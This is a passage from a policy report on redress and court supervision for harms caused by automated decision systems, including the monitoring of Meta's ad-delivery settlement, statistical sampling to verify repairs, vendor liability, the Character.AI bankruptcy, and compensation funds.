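| Objections, end of 2025 | 8,703 | About 466 | 19 months |
| Committee on actual damage, end of 2025 | About 9,000 | About 46 | 16 years |
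| SGH, mid-2026 | About 7,250 | About 300 | 2 years |

The calculation leaves out new cases and people who withdraw or move to another route, but it is accurate enough to show that the committee on actual damage could never have finished in time. The ministry put the wait at ten to twenty years, and it stopped sending the committee new cases in February 2026.

The ministry's original plan for 2025 assumed SGH would complete 14,000 settlements, but it completed just over 1,300. Fewer parents had entered the process than expected, so hiring more people to calculate damages wouldn't have been enough. In September 2026 another thousand parents had registered with SGH without taking the next step. Scheme staff should phone people like these before counting them as waiting or assuming they have lost interest.

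A scheme's rules could also specify what happens when the queue gets too long. For example, if the expected wait passes 12 months, the rules could require the administrator to pay everyone in the queue a first instalment and publish a plan for catching up. The administrator would deduct the instalment from the final award, so it would mainly bring forward money the scheme already owed.

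## Monitoring compliance

When a deployer that has lost in court says it has fixed its system, someone has to check. The checker can be a political body, the judge who gave the order, an expert the judge appoints, or a monitor, meaning a person or organisation independent of the defendant that reports on the defendant's progress.

| Who checks | Powers | Access to information | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
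| A political body, such as the Committee of Ministers | Reviews the state's plans and decides when to close the case | Mostly what the state reports, plus submissions from outside groups | Public criticism and, rarely, a referral back to the European Court |
| The court itself | Holds hearings, gives further orders, changes deadlines | Can demand reports and question officials | Contempt, fines or costs, depending on the country |
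| An expert the court appoints | Examines technical work and advises the judge | Whatever the court's order allows | None directly, but the judge can act on the findings |
| A monitor under a settlement | Tests whether the defendant has met the agreed targets | Whatever the settlement allows | None directly, but either side can take a failure to court |

Courts can impose the strongest sanctions, and one made a contempt finding over Idaho's disability budgets. But few judges can test software, and the people with that skill usually can't impose sanctions.

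### The Committee of Ministers

After a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights becomes final, the state normally has six months to send the Committee of Ministers an action plan, which lists what it will change and when. The state sends an action report when it thinks it has finished. Campaign groups and national human rights bodies can send their own accounts, which matters because the Committee has no inspectors. If the Committee is satisfied, it closes the case with a final resolution.

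Most cases get standard supervision, in which the Committee does little between the plan and the final report. Under enhanced supervision, the Committee's staff work more closely with the government, and the Committee can debate the case at its quarterly human rights meetings. Pilot judgments get enhanced supervision automatically, according to the Council of Europe. The Committee can criticise a slow government in an interim resolution. The Council of Europe can also expel a member state, but people in that state would then lose the Court's protection.

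The Council of Europe's June 2026 factsheet reports that "many" pilot judgments await full execution but gives no total. Two of the 18 it describes are still open, but the 18 were chosen as examples of what states have achieved, so the share of all pilot judgments still open is probably higher. One of the two, about unpaid social housing awards in Moldova, became final in 2009.

*Neshkov v. Bulgaria* (2015) is an example of a completed reform. The Court had already ruled more than 20 times on poor conditions in Bulgarian prisons. It gave Bulgaria 18 months from June 2015 to create one remedy to improve prisoners' conditions and another to compensate them. According to the Council of Europe, Bulgaria introduced the first in 2017 and the second in 2019, both after the deadline. It also renovated its prisons and built a new one, and by 2024 all its prisons were operating within their official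 capacity.

The Committee closed the case that year, nine years after the judgment became final. Some questions remained, including health care and crowding in detention centres for people under investigation, and the Committee will examine them in other Bulgarian cases. This seems a sensible way to recognise what a state has finished while still monitoring the rest.

A remedy can also work less well in practice than on paper. After two pilot judgments, Greece passed a law in 2014 to compensate people for slow civil and criminal trials. The Court accepted the remedy as effective, and the Committee closed the cases in 2015. But in *Vervele v. Greece* (2025), the Court found that the remedy didn't work for civil cases. People had to make a separate claim at each level of court, so no judge considered the total delay. If a case spends three years in each of three courts, each delay may seem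 tolerable even though the whole case took nine years.

The Committee is now supervising Greece on this again. Following a few real claims from start to finish would probably have revealed the problem much sooner. An automated error that passes through several agencies needs the same check, because each agency may correct only its own part and consider the matter closed.

In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a toxic waste case, the European Court of Human Rights made up for the Committee of Ministers' lack of inspectors by ordering Italy to set up an independent monitor. Italy must also draw up a strategy for the polluted area, where about 2.9 million people live, and create a public information platform. It has until 30 April 2027 to complete all three measures. Meanwhile, the Court has paused 36 applications from some 4,700 people.

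By June 2026 Italy had written the strategy and started work on the platform. Investigations were complete on about 72 per cent of the farmland it considered a priority. Italy gave the monitoring to ISPRA, the national environmental research institute. ISPRA has the expertise, but the environment ministry oversees it, so the Committee will have to decide whether it is independent enough. The platform should help either way, because residents can compare the official data with the waste they see near their homes.

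### Colombia and South Africa

National courts can supervise their own orders more closely. In each of the next two cases, the court had to monitor a large public programme over several years, although neither case concerned an AI decision system.

In 2004 Colombia's Constitutional Court combined complaints from 1,150 families who had fled the country's armed conflict. In judgment T-025, it found that the state was failing displaced people so widely that this amounted to an "unconstitutional state of affairs". The judges kept the case open and, over the next six years, issued 84 follow-up orders and held 14 public hearings, at which officials had to account for their progress.

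Officials tended to report what they had spent or how many people they had helped. The court therefore adopted indicators of whether people enjoyed their rights, such as whether a family had adequate housing. A commission of academics and civil society groups ran its own household surveys, so the judges had figures that didn't come from the government.

Spending on displaced people rose several times over, and by 2010 most had health coverage and most of their children were in school. But well over 90 per cent were still poor, and only about one family in 20 had adequate housing. In 2016 the court eased its supervision in areas where it saw enough progress and kept it in the rest. Twelve years of orders had forced the government to pay attention and spend money, but judges couldn't end the conflict or create jobs.

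South Africa's Constitutional Court ended its supervision of a social grants case too soon. In 2013 it ruled that the state's contract with Cash Paymaster Services, a company that paid out the grants, was invalid, but let the company continue temporarily so that people would still get their money. The court stopped supervising the case in November 2015, after the social security agency said it would take over the payments by April 2017. The agency wasn't ready, and told the court only weeks before the contract ended, when about 17 million grants depended on the contract.

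Black Sash, a human rights organisation, went back to court. In March 2017 the judges extended the contract by a year and ordered the agency to report every three months. They also appointed a panel of legal and technical experts, who worked with the country's Auditor-General and reported directly to the court. This let the judges compare the agency's assurances with the opinion of people who understood payment systems.

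The company needed another six months for cash payments, but by October 2018 it was no longer involved and the grants had continued. The court also ordered the responsible minister, Bathabile Dlamini, to pay 20 per cent of the claimants' costs personally. That probably worried other ministers more than a fine on the department would have, since taxpayers would have paid the fine. The panel was expensive for a single dispute, but a deployer replacing a system that pays millions of people could justify a similar one.

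### The Meta settlement

The US government's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements is one of the best-documented attempts to monitor a learned model. Advertisers on Facebook or Instagram choose an audience, but Meta's models predict who will respond and help determine which of those people see the ad. The Justice Department alleged that this skewed the delivery of housing ads by race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing.

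In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which the court approved on 27 June 2022, Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the skew. Meta also paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, according to the department's web page *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta's system works. An automatic auction decides which ad a user sees. After an ad has run for a while, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone who could have. If it finds a gap, it raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users. Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

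The size of the gap is called variance. An impression is one showing of an ad, and for each ad:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

Each group's share of the eligible audience gives more weight to people who have recently seen more ads of any kind. Suppose the eligible audience for a flat ad is 20 per cent Black, 20 per cent Hispanic, 50 per cent white and 10 per cent other, and these groups receive 12, 18, 60 and 10 per cent of the ad's impressions. The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10 per cent. The system would have to move a tenth of the impressions between groups to remove the gap.

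Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on what share of ads had to stay within a variance of 10 per cent and what share within 5 per cent. In a letter to the judge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out these targets, which rose in three stages. The first and last stages for ads with at least 300 impressions are below, with results from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

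| Measure | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% of ads | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. But the targets allow large shortfalls for individual groups. In the example above, Black users got 40 per cent less than their share of the impressions, and the ad would still meet a 10 per cent variance limit. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the audience could get no impressions without pushing the variance above 5 per cent. A separate limit on each group's shortfall would have prevented this.

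### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement required the reviewer to know about algorithmic fairness and ruled out anyone who had already worked for either side on the case. Defendants often pay for monitoring, which is better than charging the victims, but a reviewer may hesitate to upset the company paying it. Having the court choose the reviewer and set its fees would reduce that risk.

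Every four months, Guidehouse recalculated the results from figures that Meta had totalled for each ad. In the fifth report, its results matched Meta's exactly on every target. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but not the underlying counts of who saw each ad. Because Guidehouse had no individual-level data from the reporting period, it also tested Meta's method on artificial data it created.

Guidehouse did find some weaknesses. For example, Meta estimated each eligible audience from a sample of users, and some samples were too small. Guidehouse calculated that this and other gaps could have inflated the results by less than the margin by which Meta had passed. That margin was sometimes narrow. Guidehouse found that 81.3 per cent of ads met the looser race target in the last four months of 2023, when the requirement was 80.1 per cent.

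The U.S. Department of Justice agreement let Guidehouse ask for any information it needed to verify the targets, and the court could settle disputes over access. But Guidehouse had no obvious right to data on advertisers' costs or on how many different people saw an ad, because no target depended on them. An order should therefore give a monitor access to any information relevant to the harm, even if it isn't needed to verify the targets.

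The sanctions were also slow. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and how it would fix the problem. Guidehouse had to find failures in two consecutive periods, or eight months, before either side could use the dispute procedure for missed targets. The government then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before asking the court to act.

### Passing the test without helping people

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the ads that ran with the system on, which may make the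 system look slightly more effective than it is.

But the system also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by about 10 per cent on average, and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both of the groups being compared saw less of the ad. This is called levelling down. If an ad reaches 500 men and 300 women, a company can make the numbers equal without making any woman better off, by showing the ad to only 300 men.

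Meta could also have gamed the targets in two other ways. The targets counted impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also gave every ad the same weight, and up to 19 per cent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions could miss the looser race target. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 per cent had 79 per cent of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have passed while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers didn't show that Meta did this, but they suggested separate targets for small and large ads to rule it out.

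The researchers' most worrying result concerned job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), a post by Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced that the company had extended the system to these ads. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent without any label. This was only one ad in a few tests, but it suggests that Meta applied the system much more weakly where no court could enforce a target.

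*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, criticised the system for ignoring disability, national origin and combinations of traits such as race and sex. The system also left out some ads for important opportunities. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center sued Meta, alleging that the company steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public and nonprofit colleges towards white users (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*).

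Benefit offices can game targets. Suppose a court orders an agency to decide 95 per cent of applications within 30 days. The agency can reject incomplete applications on day 29 and let people reapply, which restarts the 30-day period. A monitor can catch this by also counting how many rejected applicants reapply within two months and succeed.

### After the settlement expired

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026 regardless of the figures, and the court could enforce it only until then. Little is publicly known about what happened next. Ten full reporting periods had passed by the end of April 2026, but the U.S. Department of Justice page lists only five reports, the latest from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so Guidehouse may well have written others.

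In July 2026, the latest update on Austin's page was from December 2023, and Meta had not stated there whether it would keep the system running. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government promised not to sue over the same practices only for as long as the settlement lasted. It could therefore bring a new case about more recent ads, but it would no longer receive a report every four months showing whether it had grounds to do so.

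It would have been better to require a final public evaluation before the end date and a year of published results afterwards. Outsiders could then have seen whether the skew came back, and it would have cost little compared with building the system.

### Checking a repair with a sample

A monitor with access to individual decisions can do what Guidehouse couldn't. The random sample that estimates an unknown error rate can also test whether a repair has worked. Suppose an agency says its corrected system now makes almost no mistakes. The monitor picks 300 recent decisions at random, caseworkers decide them afresh, and they find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be:

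0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 per cent

If a monitor checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, the monitor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of decisions checked, a shortcut that works only when there are no errors. With one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

If a monitor checks a random sample of 300 files and finds no errors, the system's error rate is probably below 1 per cent. But in a system that makes 200,000 decisions a year, a 1 per cent error rate would still affect 2,000 people. The errors may also fall mostly on a small group. If 15 of the 300 files belong to disabled applicants, finding no errors among them shows only that their error rate is probably below 18 per cent. To get the same assurance for disabled applicants as for everyone else, the monitor needs to check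 300 of their files.

If the monitor requires a sample with no errors, good systems will often fail. A system with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would pass a 300-file check only about 22 per cent of the time. If the monitor instead checks 1,500 files and allows up to eight errors, that system passes about two times in three, while one with a 1 per cent error rate has less than a 4 per cent chance of passing. Checking the extra 1,200 files takes more work, but it prevents arguments over a single mistake.

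The monitor should draw the sample of 300 files from the full log of decisions, without telling the agency which files it will pick, because a perfect score proves very little if the agency supplies the files. The monitor should also compare the log with another record, such as the number of letters sent, in case some decisions are missing.

### When the model changes

A clean sample is evidence only about the version of the system that made those decisions and the people it assessed at the time. If the vendor updates the model the next day, the monitor can no longer rely on the result. The result can also become outdated without any change to the software. For instance, a benefits system that works well for employees might start making mistakes when a recession brings in many self-employed applicants with irregular incomes.

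An order can require the deployer to tell the monitor before it changes the model, the data it uses or the cut-off for a decision. The monitor could then run 10,000 old cases through the current and new versions. If 150 come out differently, caseworkers can review all 150 to see whether the new version corrected mistakes or introduced them. This is much quicker than checking a new sample for every minor update, but it won't reveal problems with kinds of applicants who weren't in the old cases. The monitor still needs to check a new sample after a major update, and every few months even if the system hasn't changed.

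Some models update continuously from new data, so there's no clear point at which to retest them. A court could require the deployer to freeze the model between checks. Frozen models sometimes become less accurate over time. If the deployer objects for this reason, it could show the monitor how quickly accuracy falls and propose a shorter interval between checks.

### Conditions for ending supervision

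Supervision costs money and takes time from people who could be improving the system, so it shouldn't last forever. But a fixed end date gives the defendant a reason to delay until then, and South Africa's experience shows the danger of accepting a promise. It makes more sense to end supervision when the defendant has met conditions set in the original order.

One successful test isn't enough to end an order. If a system's true error rate is 1 per cent, a sample of 300 has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing no errors. Over ten tests, the chance of getting at least one such clean sample rises to about 40 per cent. If the order requires two clean samples in a row, the chance of passing within ten tests falls to about 2 per cent. At least one of the two should come after a major update, to show that the deployer can change the system without breaking it again.

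The judge should also ask whether the people already harmed have received the remedies the court ordered. A deployer might fix its model within months and still owe thousands of refunds. Colombia's approach of ending supervision area by area works well in such cases, because the monitor can stop testing new decisions while continuing to check the refunds.

A court order can allow supervision to resume if errors increase after it ends. The order could require the deployer to publish its error rate every six months for two years after regular supervision ends, based on samples that someone else draws. If the rate went above 2 per cent, the monitor would return without the need for a new lawsuit.

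## Preparing and paying for redress before deployment

A monitor can check a system's decisions only if the deployer kept records of them. Missing records have caused problems in many of the cases so far. TennCare couldn't identify everyone its software had put in the wrong household, and the Dutch student finance agency can't write to people whose homes it inspected before 2012. A deployer can avoid much of this by setting up record-keeping before it switches the system on, when doing so costs very little.

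### Records to keep from the first day

Above all, the deployer needs a log of every decision. Each entry should record the person, the date, the version of the model or rules, the settings, the inputs, the result and any change a human made. The log should contain the inputs themselves, not just a link to their source database, because someone may later correct the database. If a benefits office recorded a woman's income as €2,000 instead of €200 and fixed the mistake a month later, the link would lead to the corrected figure and nobody could tell why the system had refused her. At 20 kilobytes an entry, a log of 200,000 decisions a year would reach 40 gigabytes after ten years, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

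The deployer also needs a way to decide old cases again in bulk. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, this depends on the vendor, which may retire the old version. The contract should require the vendor to keep that version usable or deposit a copy with a third party. Staff could test the arrangement with a drill in which they pretend that one data field was wrong throughout March, list everyone affected and re-decide their cases. The drill could reveal problems, such as a list that takes three weeks to produce, before thousands of people are waiting for it.

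The EU's AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, and the amendments that do so took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

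The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set a broader standard that isn't legally binding. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts. Shift's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company Stakeholders Grievance Mechanisms* (2011) traces these criteria to pilot projects at five sites. The table shows what a deployer should prepare under each set of rules.

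| What to prepare | Closest duty in the AI Act | Principle 31 criteria it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A log of each decision, with the model version and inputs | The system must record events automatically. Vendor and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Equitable, because claimants can get the evidence they need; a source of continuous learning |
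| A record of who was affected | None directly, but deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is used in decisions about them (Article 26) | Accessible |
| A way to re-decide cases in bulk | None. The vendor must correct a system that breaks the Act (Article 20), but nobody has to revisit its past decisions | Rights-compatible |
| A contact channel that works in both directions | Only the notice under Article 26 | Transparent; based on engagement and dialogue |
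| A named body to hear complaints | Some deployers must describe their complaint arrangements before first use (Article 27) | Legitimate; predictable |

Six months is far too short a time to keep logs. Robodebt ran for over four years, and the Dutch student grant checks relied on a discriminatory selection process for 11 years. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to contain each person's inputs and result. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A deployer should keep its log until the last deadline for a claim has passed, which may take ten years.

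Keeping personal data that long is risky because a fraudster could use a list of people refused loans. European data protection law allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims, but the deployer should still store the log apart from the data its staff use every day, restrict who can open it and delete entries on schedule.

Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers. Most employers don't have to comply, so a rejected job applicant may have nobody to complain to. Where a complaints office exists, people also have to trust it. Ipieca's *Effectiveness criteria*, guidance from an oil and gas industry association, defines legitimacy partly as "enabling trust" among the people a procedure is for. Naming an outside body in advance to hear complaints would help build that trust.

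Principle 31 is mostly about procedure. A United Nations report on access to remedy notes that the Guiding Principles don't explain what counts as an effective remedy. A complaints office could be prompt and easy to reach but have no money to compensate people.

### Dividing the bill between vendor and deployer

Under Principle 22, a business that has caused or contributed to harm should help remedy it. When a vendor and a deployer have both contributed, somebody has to decide how much each pays.

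*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* tested whether people could make vendors pay for the harm done by MiDAS, the rule-based system that falsely accused Michigan's unemployment claimants of fraud. Five claimants sued state officials and three companies, SAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. In *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc* (2018), Judge David Lawson wrote that the system lacked human oversight and detected fraud where none existed. The claimants sued under a federal civil rights law that covers anyone who violates constitutional rights while acting for a state. The law can also cover a private company that works closely enough with officials, and Lawson let claims against the vendors go ahead.

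In a later order in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, reproduced on Justia, the court said FAST and CSG had "played key roles" in developing and implementing MiDAS. By the time Lawson considered whether the case should go to trial, SAS was no longer a defendant and only the due process claim remained. Lawson's ruling concerned only five of the thousands of people accused through MiDAS.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that two supervising officials were immune because the claimants hadn't shown that the officials had violated clearly established rights. States are usually immune from damages in federal court too, which leaves claimants to seek damages from the vendors.

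A vendor asked to pay for redress can reply that it built what its customer ordered, which is a good defence. In one case, an appeal court noted that the agency had programmed the software to find fraud when someone didn't return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers. The defence is more convincing for a written rule that officials approved than for a learned model whose behaviour only the vendor has tested. It would be fair to charge the vendor for faulty design, poor training data and false claims about accuracy, and the deployer for bad inputs, unsuitable uses and warnings it ignored. The EU's revised product liability rules will make vendors liable for some defects, but not for a wrongly refused benefit alone.

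Contracts often change this division. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Contracts also commonly cap what the vendor owes. Suppose a court holds a vendor and a deployer jointly liable for €10 million, and would normally assign 70 per cent to the vendor. Their contract caps the vendor's liability to the deployer at one year's fees, which are €500,000. If the claimants collect everything from the deployer, the deployer gets back €500,000 from the vendor instead of €7 million. If the deployer had also promised to indemnify the vendor against these claims, it would bear the whole €10 million.

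The contract normally can't reduce what claimants can claim from either company, because they never signed it. But a vendor that expects its customers to pay the claims has less reason to test its model. An indemnity is also worth very little if the company that promised it goes bankrupt. A government that buys a lot of software could refuse any cap on liability for unlawful decisions and ask the vendor for proof of insurance.

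### When the company can't pay

Character.AI's bankruptcy is a current example of what happens to people with claims against an AI company that runs out of money, although the company ran a companion chatbot, not a decision system. Users talk to bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own, and the software doesn't decide whether anyone gets a job or a benefit.

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families sued too, and the company agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11, an American procedure in which a company reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter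 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August. The company blamed the filing on its high costs, along with possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most efforts to collect on earlier claims, as Justia's *The Automatic Stay in Chapter 11* explains, and it normally pauses lawsuits too. People can still seek a share of the money even if their claim is disputed and no court has ruled on it, but they generally have to file a proof of claim, according to Bernstein-Burkley's *Ten Key Terms to Understand Regarding Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Proceedings*. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and an injured person usually ranks alongside the company's unpaid suppliers.

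Character.ai asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally gets the platform without the old lawsuits, and claimants have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million, mostly for a licence to some of the technology. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

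Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million brings the total to $44.7 million. Character.AI had reported more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

If lenders and costs took $15 million of the cash and everyone else proved claims of $150 million (both figures are invented), about $30 million would be left, or 20 cents for each dollar claimed. A family with a $1 million claim would get $200,000. Insurance might add something, and claims against other companies can usually continue. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't address how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

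Claimants also need the company's records. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's planned sale of chats on privacy grounds. The data included children's chats and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The company now says it won't transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. That is better for the children's privacy, but the chats and scores could show what the company knew about a child in danger, so the court should require that a sealed copy be kept until the claims are over.

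If a hiring-software company went bankrupt, its claimants could do even worse than the families suing Character.AI, who know what happened to their children and have lawyers. Job applicants who haven't learned that a model was biased won't file a proof of claim by the deadline.

### Setting money aside

A government that wants money for redress to be available after a company goes bankrupt has to arrange it while the company is still solvent. The main options differ in who pays and what can go wrong.

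| Method | Who pays in | If the company goes bankrupt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Each company, through its premiums | The insurer still pays, up to the policy's limit | Exclusions, and too many claims at once |
| Reserve | The company itself | The money is safe only if someone else holds it | Hard to set at the right level |
| Industry levy | Every company in the industry | The fund still pays | Careful companies subsidise careless ones |
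| No-fault fund | Usually an industry, through a levy, or taxpayers | The fund still pays | Often low payments, and less pressure to be careful |

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but the proposal never became law. It would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other serious losses, with each cap shared among everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If a court had treated 10,000 wrong decisions as one operation, the €1 million cap would have allowed at most €100 per person.

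Insurers have become more cautious about AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies such as those that protect directors. Verisk's wording might not apply to a model that only scores applicants. But general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they probably wouldn't cover a wrongly refused loan anyway. Some companies sell specialised cover, including Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

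Insurers have good reason to worry about shared models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a €1 million claim in a given year. If the risks are independent, the insurer expects to pay €10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than €20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the expected cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing €1 billion. A law that made insurance compulsory would probably need a government guarantee for losses on that scale. It would also have to limit exclusions, or companies could comply by buying policies that cover almost nothing.

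A reserve avoids arguments with an insurer. A deployer that makes 200,000 decisions a year might plan for a fault that affects 2 per cent of them and costs €1,500 a person, which would require a reserve of €6 million. A trust or a bank guarantee is safer than the company's own account, where the company can spend the money and other creditors will compete for it in a bankruptcy. American coal companies have to guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it, but some states let large companies rely on their own financial strength. Three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, so a similar exemption for large AI companies would be a mistake.

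Levies work best as a backup, for when a company has failed or nobody can identify who was responsible. British motor insurers, for example, jointly pay people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. An AI levy could depend on how many decisions a company makes about people, with a higher rate for systems with a poor record.

### What a vaccine injury fund pays

A no-fault fund pays people who show that a product or system harmed them, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which opened in 1988, is one of the longest-running examples. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella dose is $2.25.

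The program covers medical costs that other sources don't pay, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Congress set that limit in 1986, and it would now be more than $700,000 if it had kept up with inflation. The program also pays lawyers' reasonable fees, even for many unsuccessful claims, so injured people keep their whole award. By mid-2025 it had compensated about 12,000 of the roughly 25,000 claims it had decided.

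The program has been much slower than Congress intended. The law allows 240 days for a first decision, not counting suspensions. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years to decide. Some cases are easier because the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury if the injury is listed in an official table and began within a set period. Other claimants need medical evidence. The law also limits the number of officials who hear these cases to eight.

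People must generally go to the program before they can sue a vaccine manufacturer. If they accept its award, they give up the right to sue. If they refuse it, they can sue but still lose some legal protection, because a 2011 Supreme Court ruling bars them from arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

A fund for automated decisions could use the deployer's log in place of the injury table. If a faulty version decided someone's case and the corrected version gives a different answer, the fund would pay a set amount. With the log and current payment details, it could pay without waiting for a claim. This would have suited Robodebt, where the recalculation was simple, but it would work less well for a biased hiring model, because the log can't show who would have got the job. The fund could pay affected applicants a modest sum for losing a fair chance and leave them free to sue for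 more.

### Whether funds make deployers careless

The usual objection to these funds is that companies take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists disagree about whether no-fault car insurance has this effect on drivers. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that American no-fault laws increased road deaths, while Paul Heaton and Eric Helland found no such effect. Drivers also have their own safety to consider, unlike a company scoring strangers.

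A hypothetical case shows when the objection is right. A fault costs 10,000 people €1,000 each, and fixing it beforehand would have cost the deployer €2 million. What the deployer expects to pay depends on the system of compensation:

| System | People paid | Total payments | Cost to this deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lawsuits | 5 per cent | €500,000 | €500,000, plus legal costs |
| A fund with an equal levy on 200 companies | 60 per cent | €6 million | €30,000 |
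| A fund that charges the deployer at fault | 60 per cent | €6 million | €6 million |

With the equal levy, the deployer saves nearly €2 million by not fixing the fault. Lawsuits also give it too little reason to fix the fault, unless the legal costs are very high, because so few people sue. Only the fund that recovers its payments from the deployer makes the repair worthwhile. The fund would have to prove the deployer was responsible to get its money back, but it could pay the people harmed first.

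The vaccine program protects manufacturers because Congress feared that lawsuits would drive them out of a market that public health depends on. There's no comparable reason to protect a company that sells software that screens job applicants. A fund for people harmed by the software should charge the company for that harm and leave courts free to order the company to stop causing it.
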